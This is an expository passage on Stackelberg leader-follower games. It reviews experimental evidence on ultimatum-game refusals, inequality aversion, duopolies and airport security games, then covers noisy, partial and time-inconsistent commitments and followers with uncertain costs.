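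The overall refusal rate is low only because leaders seldom make the very small offers that theory recommends. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, pooled data from several meta-analyses and found that fewer than 4% of offers were a tenth of the sum or less, and that the most common offer was half. The refusal rate fell roughly linearly as offers rose, from nearly 100% for offers close to zero to nearly 0% for offers of half or more.

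A leader that knows how likely followers are to refuse each offer can work out its best offer. If followers refuse an offer of s with probability 1 − 2s, the leader's average share is 2s(1 − s).

| Offer to the follower | Probability of refusal | Leader's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 18% |
| 20% | 60% | 32% |
| 30% | 40% | 42% |
| 40% | 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

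A leader that follows the theory expects 99% of the sum but gets 2%. A purely selfish leader should offer half, and the typical offer of about 40% costs the leader very little by comparison.

The straight line is only a rough average, and departures from it can change the best offer. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, followers refused unfair offers a third of the time. If they refused an offer of 20% at that rate, the leader who made it would get 53% on average, which is more than an equal split gives.

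Leaders may also offer more than theory recommends because they want to be fair. The dictator game separates this motive from the fear of refusal, because the follower has to take whatever it gets. People still give about 28% on average, so roughly two thirds of the usual ultimatum offer does not depend on the threat of refusal. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results and finds that the difference between the two games is less clear in less developed countries.

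### Why followers refuse money

A refusal could be a mistake, or it could be a best response to costs that include more than money. The definitions of M(x) and J\* work for any cost function F, so a leader that knows how much its follower dislikes an unfair offer can include this in F, and the guarantee still holds. If refusals are mistakes, the leader needs a robust or quantal model instead.

The best-known cost function of this kind comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal results. In terms of costs, the follower minimises

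F = −(its own money) + α × (how far it is behind the leader) + β × (how far it is ahead)

The number α measures envy and β measures guilt. In the ultimatum game, a follower who accepts a share s below one half gets 1 − 2s less than the leader, so its cost is −s + α(1 − 2s). Refusing costs 0, so it accepts when s ≥ α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.4, it refuses anything below 22%. Schank and Miller report an average minimum acceptable offer of 27%, which corresponds to α = 0.59.

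*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* collects 145 estimates of α from 40 articles. An earlier set of 85 estimates averaged 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β, with large differences between people and between studies.

Any refusal is consistent with some cost function, so a better test of a function is whether it also predicts what followers do when the game changes. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the usual game with one in which the leader keeps its share even if the follower refuses, so a refusal hurts only the follower. Leaders did not know which version they were playing, and their offers were about the same in both. Followers refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the usual game and 6.5% in the altered one. Carelessness or anger alone would produce similar rates in both. The inequality model predicts the drop, because a refusal in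 the altered game only widens the gap between the two players' payoffs.

Refusals also persist as followers gain experience, whereas mistakes would be expected to disappear. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against different strangers. With experience, followers became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones. A follower was also less likely to accept a given offer if its previous offer, from someone else, had been higher. This violates the assumption that the follower considers only the present game, even though the earlier leader is gone and there is nobody to teach a lesson to.

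The experiment in *Reciprocity models revisited* poses a deeper problem for the model. It compares twelve games in which the leader could propose to keep 8 and give the follower 2, but had different alternatives. Followers refused this proposal at different rates across the games. Leaders chose it at rates ranging from 4% in one game to 86% in another, where it was the kindest offer available.

In the model, the follower compares costs only within the row the leader has chosen. A follower that also judges the leader by what the leader could have done instead has no fixed cost function F(x, y), and the rule that an extra action never raises the leader's J\* may fail. If the follower resents a low offer more when the leader had a fairer one available, adding the fairer option can raise the cost of the low offer. The leader then has to estimate a new F whenever its options change.

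The follower's motives also depend on where the money came from. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which followers who had earned the money refused unequal splits more often than followers who had been given it.

How often followers refuse an offer also depends on how experimenters ask. In some experiments, the follower states its lowest acceptable offer before it sees the actual one. This reveals the follower's whole response rule, which the leader needs. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher with this method, after allowing for the size of the offer. A leader that surveys its followers in advance may therefore expect more resistance than it will meet.

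### Larger amounts of money

Most ultimatum experiments involve small sums, with a median of $10 in the Oosterbeek data. In the inequality model, the lowest share a follower accepts stays the same as the sum grows, because the money and the gap grow in proportion. Larger sums might still make followers less willing to refuse, because a refusal then costs them more.

The model is nearly right within the usual range of sums. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that making the sum 48% larger lowers the refusal rate only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point of the sum. Followers evidently care a great deal about their relative share.

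Followers rarely refuse even low offers when the sums are much larger. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that was designed to produce many low offers and used far larger sums than earlier work. Refusal rates approached zero at the top of the range. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), followers refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one offer in 24 when it was about a year's.

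So a leader can more safely treat F as money when the follower has a lot to lose. The assumption is safer for a government setting a tax on large firms, for example, than for a shop deciding how to handle a customer's small refund.

### Duopolies in the laboratory

In the ultimatum game, the follower can only accept or refuse, and refusing is drastic. In a duopoly, the follower can choose how much to punish the leader, for example by producing only slightly more than its best response.

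*Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compares experimental markets where one firm leads with markets where both firms choose output simultaneously. The price was 30 minus total output and each unit cost 6 to produce, so the margin was 24 − x − y, the same as in the duopoly discussed earlier. Theory predicts outputs of 12 for the leader and 6 for the follower, or 8 each when the firms choose simultaneously. The researchers ran each kind of market both with fixed pairs and with new random pairs every round.

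When the firms chose simultaneously and partners changed, subjects settled at the Cournot outputs. Fixed pairs colluded somewhat, producing less to keep the price high. Subjects could therefore find profitable outputs, so miscalculation is a less plausible explanation for what happened in the other markets.

Total output was higher with a leader than in the simultaneous markets under both ways of pairing, as theory predicts, and buyers gained. But the firms did not divide output as predicted. When leaders tried to exploit their position, followers often punished them by producing more than their best response, and leaders on average produced less than 12. Given how followers responded, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the Stackelberg output.

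The inequality model gives a possible explanation. At outputs of 12 and 6 the leader earns 72 and the follower 36, whereas the Cournot outputs give both firms 64. Take a follower with α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, close to the average estimates. Minimising its cost gives this response to an output of x:

- If x is below 7, it produces 12 − 5x/7, which is more than x.
- If x is between 7 and about 8.8, it produces x, the same as the leader.
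- If x is above 8.8, it produces 12 − 5x/14, which is less than x.

The table compares this follower with one that cares only about its own profit.

| Leader's output | Selfish follower's output | Leader's profit | Inequality-averse follower's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 59.5 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 8.4 | 55.7 |
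| 12 | 6 | 72 | 7.7 | 51.4 |

If the leader produces 12, the inequality-averse follower produces 7.7 instead of 6. This lowers its own profit by about 3 and the leader's by about 21. The follower loses so little by punishing the leader because its profit is nearly flat around its best response.

The leader's best output against this follower is 7, at which both firms earn 70. The leader earns nearly as much as the 72 it would earn against a selfish follower, but it does so by limiting its output. The follower then limits its output too, because it would feel guilty about earning more than the leader.

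A robust leader that allows for losses of up to δ = 3 would produce about 10.3 units. This protects it against the punishment, since it earns about 55 against the inequality-averse follower, slightly more than its guarantee of about 53. But it could earn 70 by producing 7. A leader that knows how followers predictably depart from their best response can do much better than one that prepares for the worst.

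In fixed pairs, a follower may also punish for strategic reasons, since a leader punished for producing 12 may produce less next time. With random partners, the follower that gives up profit to punish does not get this benefit, so motives such as fairness or reciprocity are needed to explain the punishment. These motives are hard to separate from strategy in fixed pairs.

Many real leaders and followers are organisations. *Who acts more like a game theorist* (Müller and Tan, 2011) compared individuals with groups deciding together in a Stackelberg market. Earlier experiments with other games had found groups closer to the theoretical prediction than individuals. In the Stackelberg market, groups and individuals did not differ significantly when the market ran only once, and groups were further from the prediction when it ran repeatedly.

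### Attackers in security games

In security games the leader commits to a list of probabilities, so the follower has to estimate risks as well as compare rewards. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested followers in a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guard eight doors, and the follower tries to steal the treasure behind one of them. Each door has a different reward for an unguarded theft and a different penalty for being caught, and the follower sees its own payoffs and the pirates'.

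The main experiments involved 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California. Each student played 14 games, starting with $8 and gaining or losing 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average. The researchers varied three things:

- **The payoffs.** There were four sets. In one, the players' interests were strictly opposed. In the other three, small departures from the follower's best response could cost the leader a lot.
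- **What the follower could observe.** Before choosing, it saw where the guards had stood in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or it saw the exact probability that each door would have a guard.
- **The leader's strategy.** The leader played the exact optimistic commitment, its security strategy, a uniformly random strategy or a version of COBRA, the researchers' own method.

COBRA makes two changes to the standard calculation. It prepares for any response within a tolerance of the best one. The researchers set this tolerance to 2.5 points, which left three or four of the eight doors as possible targets. It also assumes that a follower with little information starts from the belief that all the leader's actions are equally likely and adjusts this belief only partly towards the true probabilities. This tendency is called anchoring. If w is the weight on the starting belief, the follower behaves as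 if the leader's probabilities were

w × (equal probabilities) + (1 − w) × (true probabilities)

In the inspection game, a follower with w = 0.2 perceives an inspection probability of x as 0.1 + 0.8x. This is above 1/10 whenever x is above zero, so the follower complies even if the leader hardly ever inspects. Anchoring helps the leader here, but the advantage disappears once the follower learns the true probability.

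The leader did much worse by assuming that followers would best-respond exactly. With the first set of payoffs and followers who saw the exact probabilities, the leader's average cost was 2.19 points with the exact commitment and 0.33 with a version of COBRA, where the highest possible cost of a single result was 10. Across all four sets of payoffs and four levels of observation, COBRA did better than the exact commitment in 14 of 16 cases. Pita and colleagues also report that simple baseline strategies sometimes beat the exact one.

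The version of COBRA that achieved 0.33 assumed that followers gave a fixed weight of 0.37 to equal probabilities, even though they could see the true probabilities on the screen. The researchers had expected it to do badly in this condition, and they conclude that anchoring may matter at every level of observation. Followers can evidently see a commitment without using it correctly, so the assumption that the follower observes the leader's probabilities can fail even when the leader publishes them.

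The loss might be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. The researchers chose three of the four sets of payoffs because departures from the optimistic solution hurt the leader. The exact commitment also relied on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour, so some of the loss would have occurred even with a perfectly rational follower that broke them differently. The leader could have avoided that part of the loss, though not the part due to misjudged probabilities, by adjusting its commitment so that the follower slightly preferred the door the leader wanted.

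### Modelling mistakes or guarding against them

COBRA's two parameters, the tolerance and the anchoring weight, do not predict which of the near-best doors people are likely to choose. In 2011 Rong Yang, Milind Tambe and colleagues fitted a quantal response model, in which people choose worse actions less often, to the choices of experimental subjects. Commitments based on the fitted model did better against people than COBRA's did.

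*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) avoids modelling the follower's decisions. When the follower departs from its best response, the method limits the resulting damage to the leader to a fixed multiple k of the follower's own loss. An attacker that loses little by its mistake can therefore do only a little harm.

The inspection game shows how this works. Suppose the leader inspects with probability x above 1/10 and expects the follower to comply. If the follower cheats instead, the leader's cost rises by 10 − 5x and the follower's by 10x − 1. The leader therefore needs

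10 − 5x ≤ k(10x − 1)

The leader has to inspect at least 73% of the time with k = 1, 48% with k = 2, and 19% with k = 10. As k grows, the required inspection rate approaches the 10% that is enough for an exact follower. Unlike a fixed tolerance, the rule covers every response, including ones that are very costly to the follower.

The robust method beat the fitted quantal response model in experiments, even when there was plenty of data for the fit. In 2013, Thanh Nguyen, Rong Yang, Milind Tambe and colleagues responded with a model in which followers weigh the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty separately, instead of calculating an average payoff for each target. A low chance of being caught may therefore attract followers more than the average payoff justifies. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, commitments based on this model did better than those based on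 the robust method.

The same study included security intelligence experts, who might resemble real attackers more than students or online workers do. The experts came closer to exact best responses than the online workers did. Even so, the leader did better against them with the behavioural model than by assuming perfect rationality, though the model's advantage over the robust method was smaller.

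These results do not show which approach is better in general. A behavioural model is limited by its data, and the experiments supply thousands of choices by people in the same game. A leader without such data cannot fit the weights and has more reason to use a robust commitment.

### What deployed schedules can show

Several security agencies have used schedules based on Stackelberg games. The ARMOR system began scheduling security staff at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a related system in October 2009. Bulinski and colleagues also list systems for US Coast Guard patrols (PROTECT), ticket inspections on public transport (TRUSTS) and wildlife protection (PAWS).

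The systems make different assumptions about the follower. The Los Angeles system used the exact optimistic method that did badly against students in the pirate game. The Coast Guard system used a quantal response model, so its schedules allowed for an attacker that does not always pick the best target.

Their use shows that agencies can compute randomised commitments for problems of realistic size and that staff can carry them out. Comparing schedules before and after adoption can show whether patrols became harder to predict. This evidence doesn't show how attackers respond, because there are almost no attacks to observe.

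Suppose that an airport without a new schedule would suffer an attack once every 20 years on average. The chance of five years without an attack is then 78%, or 88% if the schedule halves the risk. Five years without an attack are therefore only weak evidence that the schedule works, and even weaker evidence of whether potential attackers respond exactly, approximately or not at all.

The agencies also have to estimate the attacker's payoffs, which the Los Angeles model scored from −10 to 10. Even an attack on an unexpected target would not show whether the attacker had made a mistake or had responded optimally to payoffs that the agencies had estimated wrongly.

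The Coast Guard system's developers partly made up for the lack of attacks by having a team play the attackers and assess the patrols. Such a team can find weaknesses, but its members do not face the penalties or share the aims of real attackers.

Ticket inspections offer better evidence about followers. A transport agency meets many passengers without tickets every day, and it can count them while varying the inspection rate between lines or months. The counts would show part of the followers' response to the commitment. The inspection game represents this response as a sudden switch at a rate of 1/10, but passengers differ in their costs, honesty and knowledge of the inspection rate, so a real agency should expect cheating to decline gradually as the rate rises.

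## Commitments that are unseen, doubted or broken

Most leaders are tempted to break their commitment once the follower has responded to it. A transport agency whose inspections deterred every fare dodger could save money by quietly calling them off. In the inspection game, once the follower has decided to comply, a leader that inspects 11% of the time could lower its cost from 0.11 to 0 by never inspecting. The duopoly leader would rather cut its output from 12 units to 9 once the follower has settled on 6.

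A follower that expects the leader to reverse its commitment will not respond as the leader hoped. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with the point that a commitment is useful only if the leader cannot reverse it and can reliably communicate it.

### Changing the action afterwards

Suppose the leader in the duopoly can secretly change its output, but only before it learns the follower's. If the follower expects 9 units instead of the announced 12, it produces 7.5. The leader's best reply to 7.5 is 8.25, and this reasoning continues until both firms produce their Cournot output of 8. The announcement therefore has no effect, and each firm earns 64.

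The leader does even worse if it can change its output after seeing the follower's, because the firms then swap roles. The follower produces 12 units, knowing that the leader will cut its output to 6, and the leader earns 36.

A penalty for changing course can restore the commitment. Weber (2014), in *A Continuum of Commitment*, studies a leader that chooses in advance how much it will have to pay to change its announced action. In the duopoly, the leader gains 9 by cutting output from 12 to 9, but a fixed penalty of 9 is not enough to hold it to 12, because the follower can raise its own output. If the follower produces 12 units, the margin falls to zero and the leader earns nothing by staying at 12. By cutting to 6 the leader earns 36, or 27 after the penalty, so it cuts, and the follower earns 72 instead of 36. The follower can overcome larger penalties by producing more. This stops being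 profitable for the follower only when the penalty reaches about 105, which is more than the leader's whole profit.

### Seeing the action imperfectly

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) considers a leader that cannot change its action and a follower that sees that action almost perfectly. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example by computer. The example has the following costs, where S is the Stackelberg output and C is the Cournot output.

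| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | −5, −2 | −3, −1 |
| **Leader plays C** | −6, −3 | −4, −4 |

C costs the leader 1 less than S whatever the follower does, and the follower always wants to match the leader. In simultaneous play both choose C, and the leader's cost is −4. If the follower sees the leader's action, the leader commits to S, the follower matches it, and the leader's cost is J\* = −5.

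Suppose the follower sees only a signal, which reports the leader's action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. Bagwell looks for equilibria in which neither player randomises.

1. In any equilibrium, the follower correctly expects the leader's strategy. If the leader plays S for certain, the follower knows this before the signal arrives.
2. A signal of C must then be an error, so the follower disregards it and plays S after either signal.
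3. The leader's action therefore no longer affects the follower's response, and the leader can lower its cost from −5 to −6 by playing C. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain.
4. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower plays C after either signal, and the leader has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium, and the leader's cost is −4, as in simultaneous play.

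The same conclusion holds for any error rate, even one in a million, provided that either signal can follow either action. A follower that is certain that the leader played S then treats a signal of C as a mistake, whereas a signal that is never wrong would prove that the leader played C. This follower is fully rational, unlike one whose observation errors lead it to a near-best response.

Bagwell shows that if the follower always has a single best response, the game with noise has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game. In the duopoly, each firm therefore produces 8 units again. The inspection game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so it has none with noise either. If the follower were certain that the leader inspects, it would comply whatever it saw, and the leader would then stop inspecting.

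### Equilibria with randomising

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomised equilibria, which they see no good reason to do. In Bagwell's own example, one of these equilibria is close to the Stackelberg outcome.

Let ε be the error rate, and suppose the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The leader plays C and the signal correctly reports C with probability ε(1 − ε). The leader plays S and the signal wrongly reports C with probability (1 − ε)ε, which is the same. A signal of C is therefore as likely to be true as false, so a follower who sees it is indifferent between S and C. The follower can then randomise, and does so with the probability that makes the leader indifferent too.

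The leader's cost falls by 2 when the follower switches from C to S, and by 1 when the leader switches from S to C. The leader is therefore indifferent between S and C if playing S makes the follower 50 percentage points more likely to play S. This happens when the follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a signal of C.

| Error rate ε | Probability that the leader plays S | Probability that the follower plays S after a signal of C | Leader's average cost |
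|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | −4.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.375 | −4.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −4.5 |

The leader's cost approaches J\* as the errors become rarer. Its occasional use of C is what makes the signal worth heeding.

The game has another randomised equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only with probability ε. With an error rate of 1%, the leader's costs in the three equilibria are −4.99, −4.01 and −4. Turocy finds that the equilibrium closest to the Stackelberg outcome exists as long as the signal is correct at least three quarters of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of equilibrium selection to argue that rational players would settle on that equilibrium. Without the theory, all three remain possible predictions.

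*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to several leaders and followers. It shows that, for almost all costs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. This result can fail in games with special structures. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009), a leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, and even randomised equilibria do not come close to the outcome with perfect observation.

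### A follower that is unsure of the leader

The follower in Bagwell's model has no doubt about what the leader did, so it ignores the signal. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real followers nearly always have some doubt, because they cannot be sure of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

A little doubt about the leader's action is enough to restore the commitment in Bagwell's example. Suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and the leader accidentally plays the action it did not intend 2% of the time. If the leader intends to play S, the follower sees a true signal of C with probability 0.02 × 0.99 and a false one with probability 0.98 × 0.01. A signal of C is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so the follower believes it and plays C. By the same reasoning, the follower believes a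 signal of S even if it expects the leader to intend C. It therefore always follows the signal, and the leader does best by playing S. This works whenever the leader plays the wrong action more often than the signal is wrong, provided that signal errors are not too common.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also study a follower that sees the leader's action perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The leader does not know whether the follower saw the action. In their example, where each player has two actions, the leader can commit without randomising if p is at least 3/4, and plays its Cournot action if p is at most 2/3.

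In the duopoly, the leader's advantage grows smoothly with p. If a follower that sees nothing produces y, the leader's average profit from x units is

p × x(24 − x)/2 + (1 − p) × x(24 − x − y)

In equilibrium, y is the best response to the leader's actual output, and the leader's best output works out at 24/(3 − p).

| Probability p that the follower sees the output | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
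|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 71.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 72 |

The leader thus loses less than 3 of its payoff of 72 when the follower sees nothing half the time, but it can lose its entire advantage of 8 when the follower's signal is 99% accurate, because that follower is never certain of what it has seen.

### Paying to look

A follower may also have to spend money or effort to observe the leader. Suppose it can pay a small amount k to see the leader's exact output. If the follower is certain the leader will produce 12, it has no reason to pay, so it produces 6 without looking. But the leader's best output is then 9. The only pure equilibrium is again the one where each produces 8, however small k is.

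In Bagwell's example, the leader can get the full value of commitment by randomising. If the leader plays S with probability 1 − k, the follower is indifferent between looking and playing S without looking. If the follower looks half the time, the leader is also indifferent between its actions, and its cost is −5.

In the duopoly, the leader never randomises. Whatever the follower's chance of looking, the leader's average profit has a single peak as its output varies, so only one output is best. The follower therefore has nothing to learn by looking, and the leader loses its advantage. John Morgan and Felix Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that the same happens in many standard games, including competition between firms that set prices. They also find that the advantage returns if the players are not fully rational, for example if they follow a quantal response model.

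### Noisy commitments in the laboratory

In 1998, Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's argument at Humboldt University in Berlin, using real money and a game with the same incentives as his example. Three groups of 40 economics students played five rounds each, always with a new partner, and 22 other people played ten rounds. Participants drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether a signal would be wrong.

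| Error rate | Rounds | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader plays S when signals have errors. Only the first rounds with a 10% error rate came close to this, and most leaders then learned to play S. Leaders played S less with perfect signals than with 1% errors, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Participants seemed to understand the simpler game after two rounds, and some then switched for variety.

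Followers mostly believed the signal. They played C after a signal of S in only about 8% of cases, whereas in the pure equilibrium they always play C. Leaders played C in 17% of cases with a 1% error rate, and in 49% and 29% of cases in the two sessions with a 10% error rate. A signal of C was therefore much more likely to be true than false, and followers were usually right to believe it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe this situation, in which the signal is valuable because followers have doubts about the leader.

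The last rounds are also consistent with the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, in which 99% or 90% of leaders play S. However, the longest session had only 11 leaders, too few to distinguish 90% from 75%. Each player also had only two actions, and Huck and Müller suspect that with a full range of outputs, play might settle between the Cournot and Stackelberg outcomes.

In an experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004, followers had to pay to see the leader's move. Leaders largely kept their advantage when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high.

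### Committing to a range of actions

Some leaders can commit only partially. For example, a firm that builds a large plant has not promised to run it at full capacity. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, model this with a fixed list of sets that together cover all the leader's actions. The leader publicly picks one set, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously, with the leader restricted to that set. This is the ordinary Stackelberg game if every set contains one action, and simultaneous play if the only set contains all the actions.

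Suppose that the leader in the duopoly can commit only to producing at least b units or to producing fewer than b.

| Threshold b | Leader's commitment | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 12 | At least 12 | 12 | 72 |
| 14 | At least 14 | 14 | 70 |
| 18 | Fewer than 18 | 8 | 64 |

A floor of 12 is as good as a full commitment to 12, because the leader would only be tempted to produce less. Once it has promised at least 12, it produces exactly 12, and the follower knows this. A ceiling of 12 would achieve nothing, since the leader would produce 8. With a floor of 18, the leader would earn only 54, so it prefers the other set and earns its Cournot profit.

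Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader's profit always lies between its lowest profit in simultaneous play and its Stackelberg profit. Other lists can leave it with less than in simultaneous play. In one of their examples, the firms' unit costs fall as they produce more. The leader would earn 0.40 with full commitment and 0.124 in simultaneous play. It has to choose between two commitments:

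- **Inside the range:** produce more than 1/8 but no more than 1/3.
- **Outside the range:** produce any other amount.

If the leader commits to staying outside the range, the follower may expect it to produce 1/8 and respond with a large output of 0.73. Given that response, 1/8 is the leader's best permitted output, and the leader earns 0.024. A leader that fears this commits to the range instead, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081. The game has another equilibrium in which the leader stays outside the range and earns 0.124, but the leader cannot make the follower expect it.

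Overlapping sets can similarly hurt the leader. Suppose two firms choose locations between 0 and 1 and want to be near each other, and the leader must rule out either the top or the bottom quarter of the line. If it rules out the top quarter, the follower may locate at 1, expecting the leader at 3/4, which is then the leader's best remaining location. The same problem can arise if it rules out the bottom quarter. In these outcomes the leader's payoff is 0.34, compared with 0.5 in simultaneous play.

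Neither example lets the leader choose not to commit. A leader with that option avoids these outcomes, because it can always secure its lowest payoff in simultaneous play. The outcomes also depend on how strongly each firm responds to the other's output. In the example with falling unit costs, each firm cuts its output by about 0.83 units for each unit the other adds. In the duopoly with a margin of 24 − x − y, each firm cuts by only half a unit, and the general result of Bizzotto and colleagues then implies that no list of sets can reduce the leader's profit below 64.

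The same model covers a follower that learns only which set the leader's action belongs to. If a trade body truthfully reports whether the leader has made at least 12 units, the leader makes exactly 12 and earns 72, provided the follower expects it to choose its most profitable output within the reported range. So in pure equilibria, a vague report that is never wrong can preserve the leader's whole advantage, which is lost entirely if the report is precise but occasionally wrong.

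### Plans that cover several stages

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the leader would want to abandon it partway through even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem for governments in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants people not to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. But if people do build, the government will prefer building the dams to letting the houses flood, and people build because they expect this.

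The duopoly has the same problem if the follower must invest first. Suppose neither firm can earn anything until the follower pays 50 for a port that both will use.

| Leader's commitment | Does the follower build the port? | Leader's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit after paying for the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an output, before the follower decides on the port | Yes | 9.8 | 69.6 | 0.4 |
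| To an output, after the port is built | No | None | 0 | 0 |
| None (simultaneous outputs) | Yes | 8 | 64 | 14 |

A leader that can commit before the follower decides on the port promises to produce no more than 9.8 units, which leaves the follower just enough profit to cover the port's cost of 50. Once the port exists, the leader would rather produce 12 units and earn 72. If the leader is free to choose its output then, the follower expects to earn only 36 and does not build the port. This leaves the leader much worse off than if the firms had always chosen their outputs simultaneously.

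Committing separately at each stage gives what control theorists call the feedback Stackelberg solution. The players work it out backwards from the last stage, so the leader never has a reason to revise its plan. *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution* (Başar, Haurie and Ricci, 1985) reports that Simaan and Cruz showed by example in 1973 that this solution does not always leave the leader better off than simultaneous play at every stage. In the port example, the leader loses its entire profit under this solution. When the follower has a single best response, a leader can always secure its Nash cost by committing to its Nash strategy, but in a game with several stages it must commit to the whole strategy at the start. A leader that can commit only to its current action cannot promise to give up its advantage later, even when the follower's earlier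 choices depend on whether it will.

Stage-by-stage leadership can also help both players. Başar and colleagues model an economy in which workers choose how much of its output to consume, and capitalists decide how much of the rest to invest. Workers who claim a larger share reduce total output, for example through strikes. If the capitalists announce their investment at the start of each period, the workers moderate their claims, and both groups end up better off than with simultaneous choices. If the workers lead, the outcome is the same as with simultaneous choices. In the two-period version, this is because the capitalists' best response does not depend on the workers' claims.

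Başar and colleagues consider stage-by-stage commitment more realistic than committing to a complete plan in many economic settings. An institution may have to announce its current decision before others react, but be unable to bind itself for years ahead. A leader that announces its whole plan at the start also cannot adapt it to unforeseen events.

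## Unknown follower costs and repeated play

Even if the follower sees and believes the leader's commitment, it can still fail if the leader has misjudged the follower's costs. Suppose that in the inspection game undetected cheating gains the follower 2, but the leader believes the gain is 1. When the leader inspects with probability x, cheating costs the follower −2(1 − x) + 9x = 11x − 2 on average, so the follower complies only if x is at least 2/11, or about 0.182. A leader that commits to 0.11 expects a cost of 0.11, but the follower cheats and the leader's cost is 9.56.

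The follower responded rationally, but the leader computed J\* from the wrong function F. Overestimating the follower's gain from cheating does much less damage. If undetected cheating gains the follower only 0.5, an inspection rate of 0.053 is enough, and a leader that inspects at 0.11 wastes less than 0.06.

### A range of possible costs

Suppose the leader knows only that the follower gains some amount g between 1 and 2 from undetected cheating. The follower complies when x is above g/(9 + g). This threshold grows with g, so the leader only has to prepare for g = 2. By inspecting slightly more than 2/11 of the time, it secures a cost of about 0.182 for every g in the range.

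In general, the leader lists the follower cost functions F it considers possible. For each commitment, it finds its highest cost over the follower's best responses under all the listed functions, then picks the commitment that makes this cost lowest. The same proof gives the guarantee if the true function is on the list. The resulting value is at least J\* for each listed function and at most the security level.

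A wider range can raise the leader's secured cost a little or a lot. If being caught costs the follower anything from 4 to 9, the required inspection rate rises from 2/11 to 1/3. If being caught might cost it nothing, no inspection rate is sure to deter it, and the secured cost jumps to the security level of 6.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) applies this approach to games with several moves, where the leader knows an interval for each of the follower's payoffs. The leader must prepare for any action whose lowest possible cost to the follower is below the highest possible cost of every alternative. The tolerance δ from the earlier section on near-best responses also covers errors in the leader's estimates of these payoffs, but less precisely. An error of up to 1 in the gain from cheating requires δ = 1 and an inspection rate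 of 0.2 instead of 0.182.

### A probability for each type

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower has one of several types, each with its own cost function. The follower knows its type, but the leader knows only how likely each type is and minimises its own average cost over the types.

Suppose the inspected party is either the ordinary follower from the original game or a reckless one that cheats whatever the penalty. The table gives the leader's average cost for two probabilities that the follower is reckless.

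| Inspection probability | Cost if ordinary | Cost if reckless | Average if 10% are reckless | Average if 30% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.05 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The leader should inspect just over one time in ten if fewer than a fifth of followers are reckless, and every time otherwise. A leader that wants a worst-case guarantee over both types always inspects and secures 6, however rare the reckless type is.

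The Bayesian leader no longer has a guarantee for any single game. When 10% of followers are reckless, its average cost is 1.05, but it incurs a cost of 9.6 in one game in ten, even though every follower minimises its own cost. An airport that faces one attacker cannot rely on the average the way a tax office that deals with thousands of taxpayers can.

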